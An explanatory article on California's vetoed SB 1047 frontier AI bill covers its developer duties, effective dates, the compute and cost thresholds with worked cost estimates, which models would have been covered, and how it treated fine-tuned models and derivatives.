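# What California's SB 1047 would have required of frontier AI developers

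## The bill and the duties it contained

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. The Assembly passed it on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate had approved an earlier version in May and passed the amended one on August 29 by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, and the Legislature did not override the veto, so the bill never took effect. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He did not criticize any particular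 duty, and he agreed that safety protocols were necessary.

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times before it reached the governor. LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a page on a legislative tracking site, dates the final (enrolled) version to September 3 and its delivery to the governor to September 9. That version, which would have become law, differs a good deal from the one the industry was arguing over in the spring and early summer, so commentary based on earlier drafts may not describe it accurately.

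### Training, weights and compute

An AI model of the kind the bill addressed is stored as a very large file of numbers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) calls each of these numbers a "model weight" and defines it as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. During training, a computer runs a piece of text through the model, compares the result with the desired output, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, and they often find out what a model can do only by testing it.

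Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The bill's main threshold was 10^26 operations. This total is easy to confuse with computing speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. The smallest facility that the bill treats as a "computing cluster" has a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, it would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical maximum. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, which matters because the bill's first duties applied before training began.

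Fine-tuning means adjusting the weights of a trained model by training it on more data. It usually costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical records, and a malicious user might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The bill counts fine-tuning as a "post-training modification", along with giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software.

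Many developers keep the finished file of weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, while others publish it. After such an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Much of the bill's drafting reflects this difference. Some duties apply to every "covered model derivative", roughly any copy or lightly modified version of the model, while others apply only to derivatives that the developer controls. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned plain-language guide to the August text, interprets the shutdown duty's narrower wording as excluding copies of an open-weight model in other people's hands.

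### How the bill was arranged

The bill opens with legislative findings about the danger that AI without proper human control could spread weapons of mass destruction and cyber-offensive weapons. Nearly all the provisions that would have bound private companies are in one new chapter, 22.6, of California's Business and Professions Code.

- Section 22602 holds the definitions. A "covered model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, or a sufficiently large fine-tune of such a model. The "developer" is whoever carried out that training. A "critical harm" is, in outline, mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from certain conduct by a largely unsupervised model, or another harm of comparable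 gravity.
- Section 22603 sets out the developer's duties and is the longest, though only a little longer than the definitions.
- Section 22604 covers the operators of computing clusters, who would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.
- Section 22606 gives the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, the power to sue, and lists the penalties. (The enrolled text has no section 22605.)
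- Section 22607 protects employees who report problems.
- Sections 22608 and 22609 add that the duties come on top of those in other laws, and that the chapter yields wherever federal law preempts it.

Section 11547.6, a separate addition to the Government Code, would have created the Board of Frontier Models, a nine-member body within the state's existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would have written regulations and guidance under the act, subject to the board's approval. The final clauses make the act severable, so the rest would remain in force if a court struck down one provision. They also direct courts to interpret the act liberally in favour of its purposes, which has some importance because the act does not define "unreasonable risk", a central term.

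The remaining section, 11547.6.1, would have imposed no duties on developers. It would have created a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power and to be housed, if possible, within the University of California. The consortium's framework was due by January 1, 2026, but the section would have become operative only once the Legislature funded it in a budget.

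The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists obligations for developers, cluster operators and, only for retaliation against whistleblowers, developers' contractors. The enrolled text also forbids auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their reports and exposes them to fines.

### The duties in the order a developer would meet them

The table follows a single covered model from the planning of its training run onwards. The right-hand column gives the subdivision of section 22603.

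| When | What the developer had to do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Before training begins | Put in place cybersecurity protections against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | (a)(1) |
| | Build the capability to carry out a full shutdown promptly | (a)(2) |
| | Adopt a written safety and security protocol, make senior staff responsible for it, and keep an unredacted copy | (a)(3)–(5) |
| | Publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send it to the Attorney General | (a)(7) |
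| | Take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm | (a)(8) |
| Before use or release | Assess whether the model is reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm | (b)(1) |
| | Record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure | (b)(2) |
| | Take reasonable care to implement safeguards, and to make the model's actions traceable to it | (b)(3)–(4) |
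| | Hold the model back if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | (c) |
| Within 30 days | After first use or release: send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance | (h) |
| | After a material change to the protocol: publish the new redacted version and send it to the Attorney General | (a)(7)(D) |
| Within 72 hours | After learning of an AI safety incident: report it to the Attorney General | (g) |
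| Every year | Review the protocol, and re-evaluate all procedures and safeguards | (a)(6), (d) |
| | Retain an independent auditor, and publish a redacted copy of the audit report | (e) |
| | Send the Attorney General a fresh signed statement, for as long as the model stays in use or available | (f) |

The first group of duties is untidily drafted. Subdivision (a) opens with "Before beginning to initially train a covered model", but its list includes an annual review and updates to a protocol already in force, which can only come later. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the same list as things to do "prior to and during training", which is probably what the drafters intended.

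The second group of duties would have applied before a developer made the model available to the public or to commercial customers, or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. A company that wanted to use a new model to write its own software would therefore have had to finish the assessment first, even if it had no plans to sell the model.

Under the enrolled text, a developer has up to 30 days after deployment to file the signed statement, though some accounts of the bill place the filing before deployment. A derivative needs no statement if the developer has already filed one for the parent model. The bill does not require the state's permission to train or release a model. The developer would have judged the risk itself and put its reasoning on record, and the Attorney General could then have sued if the judgment fell short. This is quite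 different from a licensing system, in which a regulator reviews a product before anyone may sell it.

The bill also required developers to tell employees working on covered models about their rights and to maintain an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. Developers had to keep the unredacted protocol, test records and audit reports for as long as the model remained available, plus five years. They also had to "consider" industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, but they did not have to follow it. A requirement in section 22603 did not apply where it would strictly conflict with the terms of a developer's federal contract. This exception covered only work under that contract, so a developer selling the same model to the public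 would still have owed every duty.

### When the duties would have started

The bill names no effective date and lacks the urgency clause that would have put it into force on signature, so the default rule applies. Public.Law's *Government Code section 9600* provides that a statute from a regular session takes effect on the first January 1 after a 90-day period from its enactment. If Newsom had signed the bill on September 29, 2024, the day he vetoed it, the 90 days would have ended on December 28 and the act would have taken effect on January 1, 2025. The California State Assembly's *2025 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2024) also lists January 1 as the day statutes take effect.

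Several provisions were to take effect later. On January 1, 2026, annual audits were to begin, the nine-member board was to be in place, and the dollar figures in the definitions of covered model and critical harm were to start rising with inflation. The largest civil penalties were to apply from the same day. The bill set them as a percentage of the cost of the model's training compute and reserved them for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Government Operations Agency was to issue new compute thresholds, binding rules for audits, and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. If it missed the first deadline for the thresholds, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

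Most of the act's duties would have been in force during 2025 without its heaviest sanction. The Attorney General could still have sought injunctions and damages that year, and the smaller fines for cluster operators had no delayed start. Oddly, developers would have had to retain auditors from the start of 2026, while the agency had until the start of 2027 to write the regulations those auditors were supposed to follow. The first auditors could have had to rely on just the statute's list of contents for the report and its reference to "best practices for auditors".

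Suppose a developer had begun training a covered model in March 2025 and released it on November 1. It would have had to write and publish its protocol before training started, and complete its assessment by November 1, or earlier if its staff began using the model internally. The signed statement would have been due by December 1, and the first audit in 2026. The bill has no transitional clause, so it is less clear how it would have applied to a model whose training began before January 1, 2025. The pre-training duties could hardly have applied to a run already under way, but the duties on use or release contain no exception for older models, and a developer would have been unwise to assume one.

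Later state laws on frontier AI include some of the same duties. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not include SB 1047's mandatory audits or its ban on release. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the legislature then amended it, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, is the most recent of these laws.

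## The compute and cost thresholds, and which models would have crossed them

A newly trained model was covered only if it passed both the compute test (more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations) and the cost test (more than $100 million). A run of 10^27 operations that somehow cost $90 million would have escaped, and so would a $120 million run of 9 × 10^25 operations. (Very large fine-tunes of a covered model had lower thresholds of their own.)

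The compute figure came from federal policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers had to report to the federal government (Pistillo and Villalobos, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth as much. Some accounts of SB 1047 misstate the unit, including Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, which gave the threshold in operations per second rather than total operations.

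Covington's lawyers read the cost test as a way to keep small companies outside the bill. The California Legislature tied the $100 million to the "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assessed them. A company that ran its own data centre, or rented from a partner at a discount, would therefore have had to value its computing at the market rate, whatever it actually paid. The test excluded all other spending, including salaries, licences for training data and fees to the contractors who write or grade examples. A company could have spent $500 million on a model and remained outside the bill if only $80 million of that was compute.

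The allowance for reasonable assessment most naturally applies only to the cost, so in a dispute a court would have accepted a reasonable estimate of the cost but required a correct count of operations.

The definition describes a model already "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, but some duties applied before training, so a developer would have had to forecast whether its model would qualify. Suppose a company planned a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, liked the results and extended it to 1.1 × 10^26. It would have ended up with a covered model but without the safety protocol required before training. The bill makes no provision for this. A cautious developer would have complied with the pre-training duties for any run that might plausibly grow past the threshold.

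The $100 million threshold would have been adjusted each year for inflation using the California Consumer Price Index and rounded to the nearest $100. With inflation at 3 per cent, it would have become $103 million at the first adjustment and about $109 million at the third. Computing tends to get cheaper while consumer prices rise, so the adjustment would have made the cost test a little harder to meet each year.

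### What 10^26 operations cost

The bill gives no formula for the cost, but the arithmetic is short:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Training runs lose much of the rest while chips wait for data from memory or from each other. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for large runs in 2024, peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At an assumed 40 per cent utilization, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations need about 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million and passes the cost test. It would fail the test at prices below about $1.42 per chip-hour.

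The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. At $2 an hour, the same run costs $112 million at 50 per cent utilization and $187 million at 30 per cent. Pistillo and Villalobos, drawing on earlier work on training costs, put the cost of a 10^26 run at around $100 million. The two thresholds were therefore close together at 2024 prices, and a small fall in prices would have been enough for the cost test to start excluding models that passed the compute test.

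A common assumption in 2025 was that an H100 rented for $2 to $3 an hour, which puts the cost of a 16-bit run well above $100 million. Better hardware and lower precision can bring the cost below that. Chips can perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and under the bill, operations count the same at any precision. The table applies the formula to 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilization. The speed given for the GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, is rounded.

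| Chip and precision | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Chip-hours needed | Hourly price below which the cost test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 70 million | $1.42 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 35 million | $2.85 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2,500 | 28 million | $3.60 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 5,000 | 14 million | $7.20 |

An 8-bit run on H100s would have been outside the bill at $2 an hour ($70 million) and inside it at $3 ($105 million). For the GB200, the result depends mostly on which price is used. Owning and running one costs roughly $3.20 an hour if its purchase price is recovered over three years, and a large customer on a long contract might pay about that much. Oracle's list price in 2025 was $16 an hour. A 16-bit run of 10^26 operations would cost $89 million at $3.20 an hour and $444 million at $16. The bill does not specify whether the "average market price" includes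 long contracts, or whether the average covers all chips or only the type the developer used, so developers would have had some room to choose a price that favored them.

As computing gets cheaper, the cost test replaces the compute test as the threshold that determines coverage. On H100s at $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit, so any model that exceeds the compute threshold of 10^26 also exceeds the cost threshold. On GB200s at $3.20 an hour, it buys about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit, so a model trained with between 10^26 and that many operations falls outside the bill. The state agency that could have changed the compute threshold from 2027 had no power over the cost threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on June 18, noted that the Legislature itself might have to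 change the cost threshold if 10^26 runs fell below $100 million and proved broadly capable of critical harm.

One argument for letting the effective threshold rise is the projected growth in the number of models above a fixed one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projects 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It concludes that any law with a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. SB 1047's cost test would have raised it somewhat automatically as training became cheaper. This would be an advantage if the danger comes mostly from untested abilities at the frontier, because the law should then follow the most expensive runs and stop covering older levels of capability. But if a model at some fixed level of capability can help someone build a biological weapon, it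 can still do so after the price of training it has dropped to $20 million. The committee's staff thought that 10^26 models might prove harmless and that a 10^25 model might one day be dangerous.

### The performance test that the cost test replaced

Earlier versions of the bill handled technical progress in the opposite way. The April 16 text defined a covered model as one that met either of two criteria. The first was the 10^26-operation threshold, with no cost test. The second covered a model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match or beat the performance of a model trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Performance meant results on the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers commonly use for leading general-purpose models.

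The second criterion would have lowered the compute threshold year by year, because better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of performance with less compute. If, for illustration, the compute needed fell to a third each year, performance that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2025, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027.

This test survived into the May 16 version, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out. The June 5 amendment removed it, replacing both criteria with a single rule that covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. That rule valued the compute "at the time of training". The amendments before the Assembly committee two weeks later changed this to the start of training, which gave developers a single valuation date even if a run lasted for months.

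The change made the rule far easier to apply. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the most advanced models in June 2024 had been trained with roughly a tenth of the threshold compute. The performance test therefore compared new models with models that, as far as anyone outside the laboratories knew, did not exist. A developer would have had to predict its own model's scores before training and compare them with scores that nobody had published. The test would also have eventually covered smaller companies. At the illustrative rate above, a training run costing about $5 million would have qualified by 2027.

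In exchange, the bill stopped covering capable models trained with less compute, which soon mattered. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, scores 137.6 on it and used an estimated 3.8 × 10^26 operations in training. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, scores 139.7 and used an estimated 3.5 × 10^24, about a hundredth as many. The error ranges overlap, so the two are best treated as roughly equal. The comparison is imperfect because R1 works through problems at length before answering, which shifts some computing from training to use, and because GPT-4.5 is only a rough stand-in for the bill's hypothetical 2024 model. Still, the April test could plausibly have covered R1 within weeks of the act taking effect, though it is unclear how California could have enforced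 it against a company in China. The final test would not have covered R1, because its compute threshold was almost thirty times the model's estimated training compute.

The June 5 amendment also narrowed the definition of a covered model. A model trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of $90 million was covered under the April version of the bill but not under the amended one.

### Which models would have crossed the line

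Developers of the leading closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so almost every figure here is an outside estimate. Epoch AI explains how it makes these estimates in a list from about mid-2025. The calculation is fairly reliable when a developer publishes the number of weights and the amount of training data. A standard rule of thumb counts six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. When those numbers are secret, Epoch AI may multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. If it can't do that, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this last method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90 per cent range ran up to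 a factor of five.

The compute figures in the table come from a later Epoch AI data table, with entries up to June 2026, except those marked as coming from the older list. To make the models comparable, the cost column converts each compute estimate at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilization, rather than showing what developers paid.

| Model and release date | Estimated operations | Cost at $2 per H100-hour | Would it have been covered? |
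|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | $29 million | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 (older list) | $53 million | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5 million | No |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 3.5 × 10^26 (older list: 4.6 × 10^26) | $490 million | Yes, on either estimate |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 3.8 × 10^26 (older list: 6.4 × 10^25) | $530 million | Probably |
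| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 (older list, speculative) | $210 million | Uncertain |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | $700 million | Probably |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | $93 million | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | $14 million | No |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark (2026) | No estimate | Unknown | Unknown |

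Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 show how unreliable some of these figures are. The older estimate, which apparently came from benchmark scores, put the model below the compute threshold, and the newer one is six times higher. The newer estimate is more believable because separate evidence about the hardware supports it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the smallest cluster and shortest run would give about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilization, and would cost about $170 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Utilization would have to be below about a third for that run to fall under the compute threshold.

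It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether Claude Opus 4 would have crossed the compute threshold, though Anthropic would have known. Epoch AI thought that Anthropic had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that straddles the threshold, and its later table gives no figure.

SB 1047 would probably have covered GPT-4.5 but not its stronger successor, GPT-5. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship when it was released, and it scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index against 137.6 for GPT-4.5, but its training probably used fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training, the further training that follows a model's first long pass through its data. The compute estimate is speculative, and GPT-5 would exceed the threshold if the true figure were only 1.6 times as high.

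No useful compute estimates exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, and since GPT-5 a high score has been poor evidence that a model crossed the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149.7, level with GPT-5, but was trained on less than a tenth of the threshold compute. The available hardware suggests that many of the closed models could easily have crossed it. The largest training systems planned for 2026 have about 400,000 chips of the GB200 generation and can perform around 10^21 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilization, such a system completes 10^26 operations in about three days. Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 on more compute than GPT-4.5. Several 2026 models therefore seem likely to have been covered, but this is an inference from developers' computing capacity, not a count of known training runs.

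No known model had crossed 10^26 operations by December 30, 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, so there would probably have been no covered model on the market when the act would have taken effect on January 1, 2025. But GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both in the table, were already in training by then. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, so even a 90-day training run must have begun by the end of November. Grok 3 came out on February 17, and its estimated compute implies more than three months of training on 100,000 H100s.

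The bill's lack of a transitional clause would have mattered for these two models. California courts usually presume that a statute does not apply retroactively unless the Legislature clearly says so. But the February 2025 releases would have come after the law took effect, even if the training came before, so OpenAI and xAI would probably have had to assess both models before releasing them, using 2024 prices for the cost test. Grok 4 might have been the first model subject to the full set of requirements, depending on when xAI began training it and whether xAI trained it from scratch or built on Grok 3.

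### What counts as training compute

All these estimates assume it is clear which operations to count, but the bill refers to the computing power used to train a model without defining training. The EU's AI Act is more explicit. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, it counts cumulative compute, and one of its recitals includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model writes).

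Continued training was one possible gap. A developer might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later train it on general data for another 5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.3 × 10^26. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the additional training would apparently not have counted, because SB 1047's fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. The text supports another reading at least as well. The bill defines "fine-tuning" as adjusting a covered model or its derivative, so further work on a model not yet covered is ordinary training and belongs in the main total. The instruction to interpret the act liberally would have helped a court reach that result.

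Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. A model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. A court would be unlikely to leave that computing out and count only the adjustments, because the attempts serve no purpose except training.

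Distillation is more troublesome. It means training a new "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The best distilled models in data that Pistillo and Villalobos cite match ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, and they suggest that regulators allow for savings of up to ten times. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that a developer should have to count the teacher's training as well. They give DeepSeek-V3 as an example, since its widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, from which it partly learned. (Adding Epoch AI's estimates for the two gives under 10^25 operations, so SB 1047 would not have covered V3 either way.)

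Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it private, and sells a student model trained with 5 × 10^25. The bill did not clearly count the teacher's compute toward the student's total, so the student, the model the public would use, might not have been covered. The teacher would still have been covered. Using it to train a different model goes beyond its own training and evaluation, so the company would have had to assess the teacher and put safeguards in place first.

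The bill's wording less clearly covers the compute a company uses to generate synthetic training data or to train versions it then discards, which can be a large amount. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving discarded branches out of the count. Casper and colleagues would include them, arguing that developers could otherwise hide much of their work from regulators. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the total for developing it, including experiments, was probably higher. If that total counted, GPT-5 might well have been a covered model. However, the bill's phrase "trained using" seems to refer to the operations that produced a particular model, and a failed experiment is hard to include in that.

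The compute a model uses to answer questions after training clearly did not count. Within limits, developers can use it in place of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can typically replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26 for a customer willing to pay for long answers, and no plausible reading of the definition would have covered it. They also describe model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again, and estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the training compute. At the upper end, a developer would need 2.4 × 10^25 new operations to match a model trained from scratch with 10^26.

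Requiring both tests made such techniques more useful, since a developer needed to stay under only one threshold. Casper and colleagues recommend that crossing either threshold be enough to trigger a law's duties, so that a model below one can still be covered by the other. At $2 per H100-hour, the estimate for GPT-5 comes to $93 million, just under SB 1047's cost threshold. At $3 it comes to $139 million, and an either-or rule would have covered it. Such a rule would also have covered some cheap 10^26 runs by smaller companies, which the cost test was meant to exclude.

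A developer that decided its model was outside the bill's definition of a covered model would not have had to tell anyone or keep a record of the calculation. Casper and colleagues propose itemized accounts that an auditor could check, but SB 1047 did not require anything similar for models below the thresholds. The Attorney General would have had to find the borderline cases and then prove the figures in court.

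California's later law, SB 53, keeps the 10^26 threshold but explicitly counts compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original training. It has no training-cost test and instead reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

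## Fine-tuned models, copies and who counted as the developer

A company could also have taken on these duties by fine-tuning an existing covered model. If the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing would have cost more than $10 million at market prices, the result would have counted as a new covered model and the company as its developer. The developer would again have made its own reasonable assessment of the cost, using prices at the start of fine-tuning. The law firm Kilpatrick warned in *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* (2024) that exact costs might be hard to establish. As with the main thresholds, the Government Operations Agency could later have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold.

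On the assumptions used above for a full training run (H100 chips in 16-bit, 40 per cent utilization, $2 an hour), $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, and 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million. At those prices the compute test is the deciding one, and the cost test would become so only if the price of an H100-hour fell to about 47 cents. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, presumed that this would happen by January 2027. Newer chips come fairly close, since the same fine-tune costs about $13 million on GB200s in 8-bit at $3.20 an hour.

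Very little fine-tuning is this large. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1 per cent is about $1.4 million of computing at $2 an hour. The second route would mostly have applied to large companies that rebuilt someone else's model.

### Copies, derivatives and developers

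Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative", which the enrolled text defines as any of four things:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model, such as downloaded weights on a university's server
- a copy that someone has modified after training in ways unrelated to fine-tuning, for example by connecting it to a web browser
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million
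- a copy that someone has combined with other software, such as a model inside a bank's customer service app

Unmodified copies are on the list because of a loophole in an earlier draft, which exempted derivatives from most requirements without requiring them to belong to someone other than the original developer. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a company could have trained a model, copied it to different machines and claimed the exemption for the copies. The committee's June amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

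The same amendments replaced a proportional limit on fine-tuning with a fixed one of 3 × 10^25 operations. Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes the earlier rule, under which a model stopped being a derivative once fine-tuning exceeded 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuners would have needed to know the original figure, which many companies keep secret, so the draft also required developers to supply enough information to calculate it. The committee struck that duty because the fixed limit made it unnecessary. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the old limit would have been 2.5 × 10^25, close to the new one. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26, it would have been 1.25 × 10^26, so the fixed limit makes the fine-tuner responsible much sooner.

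Earlier drafts defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, then excluded several groups, including computing clusters. The committee's staff asked whether OpenAI could buy a cluster, use it only to train its next model, and qualify for that exclusion. The enrolled definition covers only those who performed the initial training, whether from scratch or through a large enough fine-tune. A hospital that licensed a model or a company that bought a copy of the weights would not have been its developer.

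### One released model and three budgets

Suppose company A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them and fine-tunes the model on H100s at $2 an hour.

| B's spending | Operations | What B has made | Who owes the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1.4 × 10^23 | Probably a derivative, though the text is defective | A |
| $20 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | A derivative | A |
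| $60 million | 4.3 × 10^25 | A new covered model | B |

At $20 million, B has no duties as a developer, even though it has spent twice the cost threshold, because it must meet both thresholds to count as one. At $60 million, it needs its own safety protocol before it starts fine-tuning and its own assessment before release. Zvi describes the larger model as B's responsibility rather than A's. That is right about the new model, but A's earlier protocol still has to explain how its tests address the possibility that someone will use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

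A could not have avoided liability by requiring every downloader to accept it under the licence. The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

### The gap for cheap fine-tunes

The $200,000 case is uncertain because of the wording of the definition of the third kind of derivative. The enrolled text describes a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, the text requires both conditions, so the $20 million fine-tune is a derivative and the $200,000 one is not. The $200,000 one isn't a new covered model either. This reading would leave out most fine-tuning, including A's own. A could spend $5 million updating its model and argue that the new version was outside the bill.

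The June version of the bill had no cost condition. It covered any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described it the same way in July. The bill's author added the condition in August, along with the $10 million floor in the definition of a covered model. The drafters probably used the same wording in both definitions, but the definition of a derivative needed something like "or costing no more than $10 million". There is a smaller gap above the compute limit, since a fine-tune of 4 × 10^25 operations that cost $9 million would fit neither definition.

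Other parts of the text might have closed the gap:

- The fourth kind of derivative covers a copy combined with other software, which describes almost any model in a working product. The bill still calls a model a "copy" after fine-tuning, so this clause could catch cheap fine-tunes once someone put them to use. But it would leave the limits in the third clause with hardly any work to do, and courts try to avoid such readings.
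- A lightly fine-tuned copy is still a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, so it might simply be a covered model, with A as the person who performed the initial training. This reading makes much of the derivative definition redundant.
- "The cost of which" could describe the ceiling of 3 × 10^25 operations, which does cost more than $10 million, instead of B's actual spending. The difficulty is that the same phrase in the definition of a covered model clearly sets a condition on the fine-tuner's spending.

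The bill's purpose is a better argument than any of these. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented the $10 million floor as a protection for people who fine-tune open models. He mentions no plan to release original developers from responsibility for the resulting models. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and Zvi assigns fine-tunes costing less than $10 million to the original developer.

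Law firms described the clause in conflicting ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeats the cost condition, while Pillsbury lists fine-tuned models as derivatives without it. Kilpatrick's definition omits fine-tuned copies. Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024) gives a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations where the bill sets a maximum. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the cost condition but treat any retraining below 3 × 10^25 as producing a derivative. None of these addresses the gap.

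A court would probably have treated cheap fine-tunes as derivatives, given the June text and the instruction to interpret the act liberally. A company facing a large penalty could still have reasonably argued for a literal reading. This is only an interpretation, since no court or agency ever had to apply the text.

Even on the literal reading, A would have kept some responsibility for cheap fine-tuning, because its testing procedure would have had to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", including fine-tuning of any size.

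### Could a developer answer for other people's fine-tuning?

The committee's staff wrote that, under the fixed limit, the original developer had to guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning of up to nearly a third of the original compute, and that "It is not clear that this is possible." OpenAI told customers that its models' behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or about 65 million times as many.

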